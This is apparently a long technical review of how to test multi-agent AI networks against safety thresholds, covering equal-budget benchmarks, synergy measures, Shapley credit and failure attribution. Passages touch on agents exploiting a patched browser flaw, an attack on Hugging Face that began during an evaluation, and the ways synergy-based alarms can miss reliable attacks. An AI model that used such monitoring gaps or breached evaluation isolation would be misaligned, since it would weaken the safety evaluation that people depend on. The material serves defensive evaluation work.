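He and colleagues tested groups on tasks where every member had the same information, such as the 198 very hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond. They also tested groups on tasks where each member had only part of the information, such as the 65 tasks in HiddenBench. Each HiddenBench task is a choice among three options. The facts that all four agents can see favor a wrong option, but their private facts, taken together, favor the right one.

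| Task and method | Accuracy | Budget, in independent agents | Pass@n at that budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, shared message board | 90.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, two-round debate | 89.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% | 0 |
| HiddenBench, shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% | 2 |
| HiddenBench, two-round debate | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% | 2 |
| HiddenBench, three-round debate with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% | 3 |
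| HiddenBench, agents forward only their private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% | 3 |

Each of these groups had four agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with public weights. With an even smaller model, three existing ways of organizing agents did not significantly beat the equal-budget vote on any of six benchmarks with shared information.

On HiddenBench, even the message board reached level two, but only because most independent agents chose the wrong option, which made their vote wrong too. Forwarding facts worked better than debating because debaters tended to send conclusions drawn from partial information, which other agents then adopted.

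The group's 31-point lead over pass@n depends on the independent agents lacking most of the private facts. When He and colleagues gave one agent all the facts and the same budget as the group, it scored 94.2%, almost as high as the group's 95.9%. The group's lead therefore came mainly from combining its members' information. Combining information could still be dangerous if the facts belong to different owners and no single agent would normally see them all.

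He and colleagues conclude that interaction helps only when it gives agents information they couldn't gather alone. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found large gains from interaction even though every agent started with the same information. Their agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with several levels each. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five separate agents solved 2.2%. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the five separate agents, but matching a team's results took 33 separate agents and almost five times the team's tokens. In one game, the teams succeeded 65% of the time, while a single agent failed in all 64 attempts. Giving one agent five times the usual number of moves didn't close the gap.

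These gains came from sharing progress. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs one hour for the first and five for the second, and another needs the reverse. Each would take six hours alone, but if they share each solution as soon as it is found, they finish in two. This works only if the agents can tell when a stage is complete. On Terminal-Bench, where feedback is less reliable, Park and colleagues found that pairs of communicating agents did slightly worse than the better of two separate agents. So the conclusion of He and colleagues seems right if "information" includes what agents discover while working.

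### Groups that organize themselves

He and colleagues also tested whether identical agents would organize themselves. Each of four agents could read only one message but could give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read all the facts and became a hub. Accuracy was 49.6% when agents couldn't transfer allowances and 67.7% when they could.

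The group used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, with about two thirds going to coordination. Pass@n at that budget was 80.1%, so the group stayed at level two. When the agents could discuss their roles first, accuracy rose to 82.2%, but the lead over pass@n wasn't significant. A group whose hub the researchers had chosen scored 86.3% with about half as many tokens and reached level three.

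Self-organization depended heavily on the model. Of the six models tested, four never formed a hub and one did so in 4.5% of runs. An evaluator who tested the same arrangement with any of those five models would have seen little or no self-organization, so replacing the model in a network is a good reason to repeat the test.

### Testing an open population

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for collective ability on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than two million members at the time. The study used "probing agents", which looked like ordinary members but posted test tasks and didn't guide the discussions that followed. The test had three tiers, each meant to check an ability that the tier above requires.

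| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts without replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Answer a very hard question from Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 98.4% | At least one comment was correct for 0.19% of questions, and the discussion as a whole for 0.14% |
| Information synthesis | Solve a grade-school math problem whose facts are in separate comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
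| Basic interaction | Reply with the next number in a sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

Moltbook's large number of agents did not by itself produce any measurable collective ability. Moltbook scored 0.19% on the hard questions, which amounts to four questions. GPT-5.2 alone scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 15.7%, even though Li and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning. On the 35 questions that received any comments, at least one comment was right 11.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions.

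This is stronger evidence about what Moltbook's agents tend to do than about what they can do. They had little reason to answer, and when they did try the math problems, they nearly always succeeded. The hard questions received 111 comments, about one for every 19 questions, so the agents put almost no effort into them. A better test of capability would be to pay the agents for correct answers, up to the cost limit in the threshold.

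A designed team can do far more than Moltbook with far fewer agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Unlike Moltbook's members, these agents all worked toward one result.

Designed teams are also easier to test. An evaluator can fix their membership, record every token, and run the same agents again with their messages turned off. In an open population, members come and go, and nobody can turn off messages between two million agents that belong to other people. Each test may also change the population, since agents can remember the tasks or post the answers. An evaluator can usually do no more than compare the population with a few models that its members are known to use, as Li and colleagues did.

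### What direct tests leave out

Testing every group that twenty agents can form would cost more than $5 billion, assuming 29 runs per group at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Testing only the agents with the best individual scores could miss capable groups, because *Compositional RL* (2026) found that these scores are poor predictors of what a model adds to a group. The method of collaboration was a much better predictor. With a limited budget, it therefore seems better to try several methods on a few varied groups than one method on many groups.

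The way identical agents are organized can change their results a great deal. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways to use 100 copies of one model on 12 long tasks with automatic scoring. On ten of the tasks, the best of ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents. On a task that involved writing a formal mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. The teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where both were tried. Teams in which a manager assigned the work did worse than separate agents on all three tasks where the two were compared. An evaluator who tried only one large team or a managed one would have underestimated what these agents could do.

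A group's score also depends on its prompt. In a test by He and colleagues, four agents had to answer questions that required reading more documents than any one of them could open. They answered 20.0% of the questions correctly when they organized themselves and 86.1% when they followed a prompt written by the same model. A test that only let the agents organize themselves would have missed most of the group's ability.

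In one task, Wang and colleagues asked agents to exploit a browser flaw that had already been fixed, with each agent confined to its own virtual machine. Nobody could responsibly post a real hacking task on Moltbook, since that would invite strangers' agents to commit a crime. An evaluator can instead test an isolated copy of the network, but the copy may lack the memories, passwords and human contacts that make the real one capable. Isolation can also fail, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an evaluation. Another option is a harmless task with a similar structure, such as finding a planted file by combining clues from several simulated companies. Success would show that the network can coordinate, but not that it has the technical skill for an attack.

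### Equal budgets or unlimited budgets

Tests with equal budgets are the right way to find out whether interaction helps, because both sides can make the same number of attempts. But a group can become dangerous through extra computation alone. In the example with a 30% success rate, four agents that never communicate would pass a 70% threshold if a perfect checker chose among their answers. Their score would equal pass@4, so they could never reach level three, even if more agents joined them.

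The teams playing ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, gained a lot from interaction but solved only 8.0% of the games. A group's level on the ladder therefore can't replace its score. The self-organized group that scored 82.2% was at level two but would have passed an 80% threshold. A slightly more accurate group was at level three mainly because it cost less.

For a safety threshold, the evaluator should first test the group with the largest budget the threshold allows. If the threshold sets no limit, the evaluator can raise the budget until the score stops improving or the money runs out. A small test may be misleading. Park and colleagues found that separate agents did better than teams when budgets were low, because coordination used up effort before it improved results. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the average advantage of teams of ten over separate agents rose from 10% with ten agents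 to 27% with 100.

If the group passes, running separate agents at the same budget can help the developer decide how to respond. If the separate agents also pass, cutting the links between agents won't remove the danger, and the developer may need to restrict the model itself or limit how much computation each user can buy. If only the communicating group passes, limiting messages or shared files might bring it back below the threshold.

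## Measuring synergy with information theory

To compare a group with agents working separately, an evaluator has to run both, but information theory offers a method that needs only records of what the agents did. It tests whether the agents' actions together contain information about an outcome that no single agent's actions contain. In principle, an observer could apply it to the logs of a live network without setting any tasks or blocking any messages.

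### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible results have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

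Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Mutual information measures how much information two agents' actions together give about an outcome, but not how that information divides between them. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which separates information that only one source provides (unique), that each source provides separately (redundant), and that the sources provide only in combination (synergistic). *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter alone reveals the message, so the information is synergistic. The information in two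 copies of the unencrypted letter would be redundant.

For two sources with unique information U₁ and U₂, redundancy R and synergy S, the equations are:

I(X₁; Y) = U₁ + R

I(X₂; Y) = U₂ + R

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Y is whether they differ. Seeing either coin alone leaves the odds even, so each coin gives 0 bits about Y on its own, and U₁, U₂ and R are all zero. Seeing both coins determines Y, so together they give 1 bit, all of which is synergy. Computer scientists call this relationship XOR, for "exclusive or".

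Now suppose the second coin always lands on the same side as the first, and Y is that side. Each coin gives 1 bit about Y, and both together still give only 1 bit, so the whole bit is redundancy.

*Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (Sevostianov and Feinerman, 2024) points out that subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves S − R. Comparing the whole with the sum of its parts therefore gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a system with plenty of both can score the same as one with neither.

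### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this decomposition to study groups of ten agents playing a game. Each agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's numbers and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

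If the target is 143 and all ten agents choose 14, the total is 140. If they all switch to 15, the total is 150. Agents that always react in the same way will keep alternating between totals that are too low and too high, so some must change their numbers while others keep theirs.

The game requires coordination, but winning it doesn't mean the group is more capable than one agent. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Riedl designed the game to study coordination, not to show that teams beat individuals.

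Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the personas and also told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

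### Three tests for synergy

All of Riedl's tests use time-delayed mutual information, which is the mutual information between a system's state at time t and its state ℓ steps later. An agent's state X is how far its number is above or below an equal share of the target, sorted into two bins. The group's state V is its error, the total minus the target.

The pairwise test decomposes what two agents' current states reveal about both agents' next states:

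I(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t); Xᵢ(t+ℓ), Xⱼ(t+ℓ)) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Riedl calculates S for each of the 45 pairs in a group and takes the median.

The "practical criterion" starts with what the group's current error reveals about its future error, then subtracts what each agent's state reveals about that future error:

I(V(t); V(t+ℓ)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+ℓ))

A positive score means that the group's own state is more informative than all its members' states, counted separately and added up.

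The triplet test measures how much three agents' states together reveal about the group's future error, I₃, and compares this with the most informative pair among them:

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂)

If G₃ is above zero, no pair of agents has all the information that the three have together. But the extra information may not be synergy, because it could be unique to the third agent.

Short records rarely give a result of exactly zero, even for agents with no connection, so Riedl compared each result with results from shuffled data. One method swaps the numbers among agents within each round, which keeps each round's total but destroys any consistent roles. Another rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which breaks up longer patterns over time. If the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the pattern that the shuffle destroyed probably contributed to it.

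### What the groups did

The pairwise test was significant for 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. The practical criterion was significant for only about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although tests that combined many groups were highly significant. So the practical criterion may show that groups of a certain kind tend to coordinate, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether one particular network does.

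Triplets of agents gave significant information about the group's future error only with the theory-of-mind prompt. Even then, G₃ was around zero, so three agents gave no more information than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that these groups became stable because agents aligned with the shared feedback, without more complex coordination among three agents.

The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups won. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the two together did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets redundancy as a sign that agents shared a goal, and synergy as a sign that they had complementary roles. This interpretation fits the game, because agents that all react the same way overshoot the target, and agents that act differently but don't follow the feedback get no closer to it.

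The evidence for this is modest. It comes from one game. Losing groups also play longer, which gives them more time to develop patterns, so Riedl measured synergy and redundancy only over the first ten rounds and adjusted statistically for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. A separate analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved results by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

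### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

In an October 2026 position paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas criticize AI researchers for using "synergy" and "emergence" to mean many different things, including a team's gains over independent agents. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if the system's parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

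Riedl and Rosas don't insist on calculating every term. In one study they discuss, people answered questions with and without help from an AI model. On questions the model couldn't answer alone, its own answers carried almost no information about success, so there could be little redundancy or information unique to the model. People still did better with the model's help, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the improvement to synergy. An evaluator could use the same approach for a network by choosing tasks that every member fails alone. But Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if the AI only prompts someone to use knowledge they already had. In a network, that could mean only that one agent wrote a better prompt for another.

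Riedl and Rosas consider several objections. To researchers who may think simpler measures are enough, they reply that these are useful, but that mutual information alone can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. They see existing mathematical tools for interactions among three or more parts as complementary, because those tools describe the structure of interactions but not the type of information that results. A harder objection is that the parts of a language model, teams of agents, and people working with AI have too little in common for one measure. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ and say that experiments will have to show whether the comparison is useful.

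Their requirement would make claims about emergence more precise, but it doesn't distinguish teamwork from repeated attempts. Suppose two agents work on a task without communicating, each succeeds half the time, and a perfect checker accepts a correct answer from either. Each agent's result gives 0.31 bits about whether the pair succeeds, and both results together give 0.81. S − R is therefore 0.19, so if R can't be negative, synergy is at least 0.19 bits. This synergy comes from the checker's rule, since the agents don't communicate. Riedl and Rosas do tell researchers to show that any synergy they report came from interaction, which would require a comparison with agents that can't interact.

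### Choosing a definition and a signal

The three equations for two sources have four unknowns, so researchers need a separate definition of redundancy before they can calculate synergy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to defining it, with no consensus on which is best. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a job succeeds only when two agents both do their part, and each does so half the time. One definition that Riedl and Rosas use gives 0.50 bits of synergy, and another gives 0.31.

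Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticized this definition because two sources can give the same amount of information about different things, and proposed another.

This affects Riedl's pairwise test, which uses Williams and Beer's definition. Suppose two agents never interact, and each repeats its own last move, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each agent's current move gives 1 bit about the pair's next moves, and both together give 2 bits. Williams and Beer's definition counts 1 bit as redundant and none as unique, so the remaining bit has to be synergy. The two agents would therefore appear strongly synergistic, although it would be natural to say that each has 1 bit of unique information.

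A comparison with shuffled data corrects this error only if the shuffle breaks the links between agents but preserves each agent's habits. Riedl's results depended heavily on the choice of comparison. When Riedl sorted the agents' numbers into three bins and removed simple trends over time, pairwise synergy was significant with the plain and persona prompts but not with the theory-of-mind prompt. When Riedl instead removed the behavior expected from a simple agent that mechanically halves the range, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant synergy.

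A better definition may not solve every problem. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that, with three or more sources, no definition can follow Williams and Beer's basic rules, avoid negative amounts, and also satisfy the "identity axiom", which would give the natural answer for the two unconnected agents. Sevostianov and Feinerman propose avoiding this conflict with a modified set theory, but they haven't proved that a solution exists for every number of sources.

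The practical criterion avoids the choice of definition, but someone still has to choose the group signal V. Suppose two agents each vote yes or no at random in every round, but their votes either match in every round or differ in every round. The score is 1 bit if V is whether the votes differ, but only 0.07 bits if V is whether both agents vote yes, although the agents' behavior is the same in both cases. Riedl could choose a sensible signal because the game had a known target. An observer looking for an unknown ability in an open network wouldn't know which outcome to measure.

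The criterion also subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it. If the group's state and each of ten identical agents provide the same 1 bit about the group's future, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive.

### Too little data and too many terms

Estimates from small samples tend to exaggerate mutual information. If the sources have a possible states, the target has b, and there are N independent observations, the average error is roughly

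(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

In the pairwise test with two bins, the sources and the target each have four states. Over 20 rounds, the present behavior of two agents acting at random would seem to share about 0.3 bits of information with their future behavior. With three bins, keeping the error that small would take about seven times as many rounds. Riedl corrects for this bias, but the corrections can't replace missing data.

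With more than two sources, the decomposition also has to include terms such as the information available either from one agent or from two others together. The number of terms is two less than a Dedekind number, according to *Bits and Pieces* (2020).

| Sources | Terms in the full decomposition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |

*The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) describes a method that works for up to five sources, and estimates that one table needed for six would probably exceed 400 gigabytes. A full decomposition for 1,200 agents is therefore infeasible. Testing only pairs and triplets is practical but can miss the most important combinations. For example, if ten agents each hold one piece of a randomly generated code, and reconstructing it requires all ten, pairs and triplets of agents may have no information about it.

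O-information is a summary measure that avoids the long list of terms. For n agents it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all except Xᵢ)]

A positive O-information means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one means that synergy does. Two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ have an O-information of −1 bit, while three copies of one coin have +1 bit. Calculating O-information for n variables requires no choice of target and only 2n + 1 entropies. But a six-agent system that combines one group of each kind would score zero, the same as six unconnected agents. Riedl and Rosas recommend calculating O-information for separate parts of a large system and reporting the total strength of the dependence. The measure still requires a lot of data, because even for ten agents with two states each, the joint entropy depends on the probabilities of 1,024 combinations.

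### Synergy without interaction

Agents can appear synergistic because they respond to the same surroundings. In *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026) simulated three variables that did not affect one another but all responded to the same randomly changing environment. When the strength of each response stayed constant, the O-information could never show synergy. When the strengths changed over time, it could switch from redundancy to synergy. Trading agents that react to the same prices, with sensitivities that change over time, might set off a synergy alarm in the same way.

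Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues conclude that observation alone may not show where collective behavior comes from. An evaluator who can intervene could cut the links between agents and see whether the synergy disappears. Turning off messages may not be enough, because agents can also respond to what they see others do. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), a language model controlled simulated particles through separate queries with no memory. Each query showed only a particle's neighbors, yet mixed traffic separated into one-way lanes.

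### From synergy to capability

Riedl's experiments with other models show that groups can have synergy and still fail. Groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, won between 5.5% and 14% of their games, depending on the prompt. Most got stuck alternating between totals that were too high and too low, but the pairwise test for synergy was highly significant across these groups as a whole. Even the two coins in the XOR example, which can't do anything, have as much synergy as two coins can have about a yes-or-no question.

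A highly capable network can also have almost no measurable synergy about its success. Mutual information about an outcome can't exceed the outcome's entropy. If a network succeeds at a task half the time, its members' actions can provide at most 1 bit of information about whether it succeeds. At 90% reliability the maximum is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. A network that always succeeds scores zero, as does one that always fails. An alarm based on this measure could therefore become less likely to go off as an attack became more reliable. An evaluator could measure synergy about something that still varies, such as the time an attack takes, but would have to know in advance what to record.

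Identical copies can be dangerous without synergy. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each attack a different company through the same software flaw, and all the attacks succeed unless the software maker has already fixed it. The result of any one attack reveals the results of all the others, so the information is purely redundant. If the attacks succeed, the damage is still about 1,000 times what one copy could do.

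An evaluator therefore shouldn't use synergy to decide whether a network has crossed a capability threshold. Synergy may be more useful for planning a response once a test has shown the network is dangerous. Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as fragile and redundancy as robust. If an attack depends on two agents that each hold half of a password, stopping either agent should stop the attack, unless someone else has its half. By contrast, stopping one of the 1,000 copies would protect only one company.

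## Working out which components supply the capability

Once a test shows that a network has crossed a threshold, the evaluator needs to know which components supply the capability. If the network crossed because of a new orchestrator, other networks that adopt it may cross too. If removing one component would bring the network back below the threshold, the operator may not have to shut everything down. And an evaluator who can't watch 1,200 agents closely may be able to watch the ten that contribute most to the capability.

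### Leave-one-out tests and Shapley values

In a leave-one-out test, the evaluator runs the network without one component and records how much its result falls. If v(S) is the result of coalition S and N is the whole network, component i scores

v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose a task needs a planner and a coder, and a network has one planner and two equally good coders. An agent scores 1 if the network fails without it and 0 otherwise. The planner scores 1, but each coder scores 0 because the other can replace it. These scores suggest that the coders don't matter, although the network would fail if both were removed.

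The Shapley value, which economists have also used to divide the risk of a financial crisis among banks, takes account of such substitutes. It imagines that the components join one at a time. A component's marginal contribution is the change in the result when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Bᵢ and i) − v(Bᵢ)]

The sum runs over the n! orders in which n components can join, and Bᵢ is the set of components that joined before i.

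| Order of joining | Component that makes the task possible |
|---|---|
| Planner, coder 1, coder 2 | Coder 1 |
| Planner, coder 2, coder 1 | Coder 2 |
| Coder 1, planner, coder 2 | Planner |
| Coder 1, coder 2, planner | Planner |
| Coder 2, planner, coder 1 | Planner |
| Coder 2, coder 1, planner | Planner |

The planner makes the task possible in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and each coder's is 1/6. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Every leave-one-out score is 0, but each agent's Shapley value is 14/3.

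*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only division of credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole network's result, components with identical effects get equal shares, and a component that never changes the result gets nothing. The fourth condition is that if the result is the sum of two scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares of those scores. The paper also subtracts the cost of running each agent before dividing the credit. That would suit a threshold with a cost limit, because an expensive agent uses up money that the others could spend.

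The components can also be modules within an agent. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) used Shapley values to compare an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules.

### Which removal would stop the network

Neither method directly identifies which set of components an operator should remove. In the example, removing either the planner or both coders is enough to stop the network from doing the task. Now suppose that in another network, either the planner alone or the two coders together can do the task. The Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but the operator would have to remove both the planner and at least one coder. The leave-one-out scores are all 0, so no single removal is enough, but the scores don't show which pair to remove.

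An evaluator can identify which components supply a capability by listing every group that can do the task but would fail if it lost any member. To stop the network from doing the task, the operator must remove at least one member of each group. For a large network the list will probably be incomplete, so the operator should test whether the remaining network can still do the task after any removal.

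Shapley values also don't show which addition carried the network over the threshold, because they average over every order in which the agents could have joined, including orders that never happened. If the planner joined first and coder 1 second, coder 1 carried it over. The agent that carries a network over the threshold may also have supplied little of its ability. Suppose the threshold is a 90% success rate, and one agent raises the network from 20% to 85% before another raises it to 91%. The second agent carried the network over, but the first supplied most of the ability. It therefore makes sense to divide credit for the success rate as well as for crossing the threshold.

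### The cost of testing coalitions

Exact Shapley values for n components require results for all 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one, while leave-one-out tests need only n + 1 results. For ten components, that is 1,024 results compared with 11.

An evaluator can estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders in which to add the components. Suppose a network has 20 components and adding one never makes the result worse. For each order, the evaluator can find the component that makes the task possible in at most five tests, by halving the range of candidates each time. A hundred orders would take up to 500 tests and give each component's value with a standard error of at most five percentage points. At 29 runs per test and $168 per run, as in the earlier estimate for twenty agents, this could cost up to $2.4 million. The halving method fails if extra agents interfere with one another,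 as they did in the Minecraft tests by Kim and colleagues.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation. It masks one agent in a recorded run and counts the fall in the score as that agent's credit. The paper describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is a leave-one-out score, so it can overlook agents that can substitute for each other.

### How the other agents react

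Removing an agent also changes what the others do. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) points out that each removal requires a new debate among the remaining agents. The new debate may go differently for reasons that have little to do with the missing agent. The paper proposes an approximation that takes less computation and relies on the agents' introspection, but an agent may not accurately predict how it would have answered without a message it has already read.

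Scoring also adds noise. When Jiang and colleagues had a model score the same medical answers three times, the three scores differed for at least one coalition on 22% of the criteria.

When an evaluator removes a component, they have to decide whether the other agents may adapt. Holding the others' behavior fixed helps show what the component did in one particular run. To find out whether removing it would make the network safe, it is better to let the others adapt for as long as they could in real use, because a network that fails an hour after losing its planner may have a coding agent doing the planning by the next day. The result also depends on whether anything replaces the component. Most networks would stop if their orchestrator vanished, but a simple program that assigns tasks in turn might be enough to restart some of them.

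### Credit for each agent's findings

Developers face a similar problem when they train agents as a team. He et al., who proposed the equal-budget ladder, trained agents to find contradictions planted in software documentation. One option was to reward every agent with the group's score. They argue that this hides what each agent contributed. In their example, three agents look for four contradictions, and each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score while each false one subtracts 0.0625.

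| Agent | Claims | Reward for own success | Shared reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two correct | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | One correct, which Agent 1 also found, and one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 3 | Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

The shared reward gives Agent 3, which found nothing, as much as the agents that found something. Under Shapley credit, Agents 1 and 2 split the credit for the finding they both made, and each agent is penalized only for its own false claims.

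This calculation needs no new runs, because the group's answer is a list of its members' claims, and the researchers can work out any coalition's score by deleting everyone else's claims. But an agent may have found a contradiction only because another agent's message pointed to it. To allow for this, the method passes half of each positive share to the agents whose messages the finding cites. It also keeps the shared reward, with a weight of one quarter.

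Before training, 33.3% of the contradictions that groups of four reported were correct. Training with this credit raised that share to 58.4%, while training with the shared reward alone lowered it to 15.3%. The groups trained with this credit still found only 9.2% of the planted contradictions, so the method mainly taught a small model to make fewer false claims.

### Tracing a result through the logs

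Logs can help an investigator assign credit without rerunning the network. A typical record gives the step number, identifies the agent that acted, and includes its messages, reasoning or tool calls, according to *RecordRoute* (2026). The investigator starts with the result and works backward. If the financial report gives the wrong revenue, the investigator can look for the same figure in Agent D's analysis, then in the data C extracted, then in the filing B found. METR traced assignments back through the OpenAI agents' messages in much the same way.

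*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) automates this kind of search. It links steps that are connected by a handover or that share a number, name or phrase. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the final result, and any linked steps in which other agents produced or supplied what that agent used. A language model then reads this shorter record and picks the step where the run went wrong. On two collections of failed runs, one averaging 156 steps per run, the method was slightly more accurate than the best of ten earlier methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

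Jiang and colleagues estimate Shapley values from a single log. They use a model to identify the information that supports the final answer and work out which sets of agents could have supplied it. On 50 medical questions, the estimated rankings of three agents had a correlation of 0.81 with rankings from exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out rankings. The estimates cost a seventh as much as the exact values. But the agents worked separately, so the test left out the interaction that makes attribution hard.

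A log records only what happened. If the planner gave all the work to coder 1, the log shows no contribution from coder 2, but the network would still work without coder 1 because coder 2 could take over. Logs are therefore better for learning how a network did something than for predicting what would stop it.

Patterns across many logs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 successful attacks on AI agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the attacks, but 84.6% of the benchmark's labeled tasks used that route, so the high share does not by itself show that the route is especially dangerous.

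Some researchers argue that a claim about what caused an agent's behavior needs an experiment. The investigator restores the system to a point partway through the run, changes only the suspected part of the history, and lets the agent continue. Restoring a system accurately is difficult. In one test, with a fixed program in place of the model, copies restored from identical snapshots always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. None of the differences changed the final grade, but a network spread across several companies would have far more hidden details to restore.

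### How accurate failure attribution is

As errors spread from agent to agent, they obscure the original cause, and finding that cause has become its own research area, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. For each failure, experts marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success, and the agent that took it. Three experts spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

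In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best at finding the exact step, at 14.2%. Results had improved a lot by late 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that follows information backward from the visible failure and marks where errors enter, spread or get corrected. It also checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Without rerunning anything, a model then estimates whether fixing each of up to four suspect steps would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models.

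| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
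| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The long logs come from one carefully designed system, and the short ones, which have about nine steps, come from automatically generated teams. Small differences in the last three rows mean little. Judging by the percentages, Zheng and colleagues used only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at finding the step comes from a single log.

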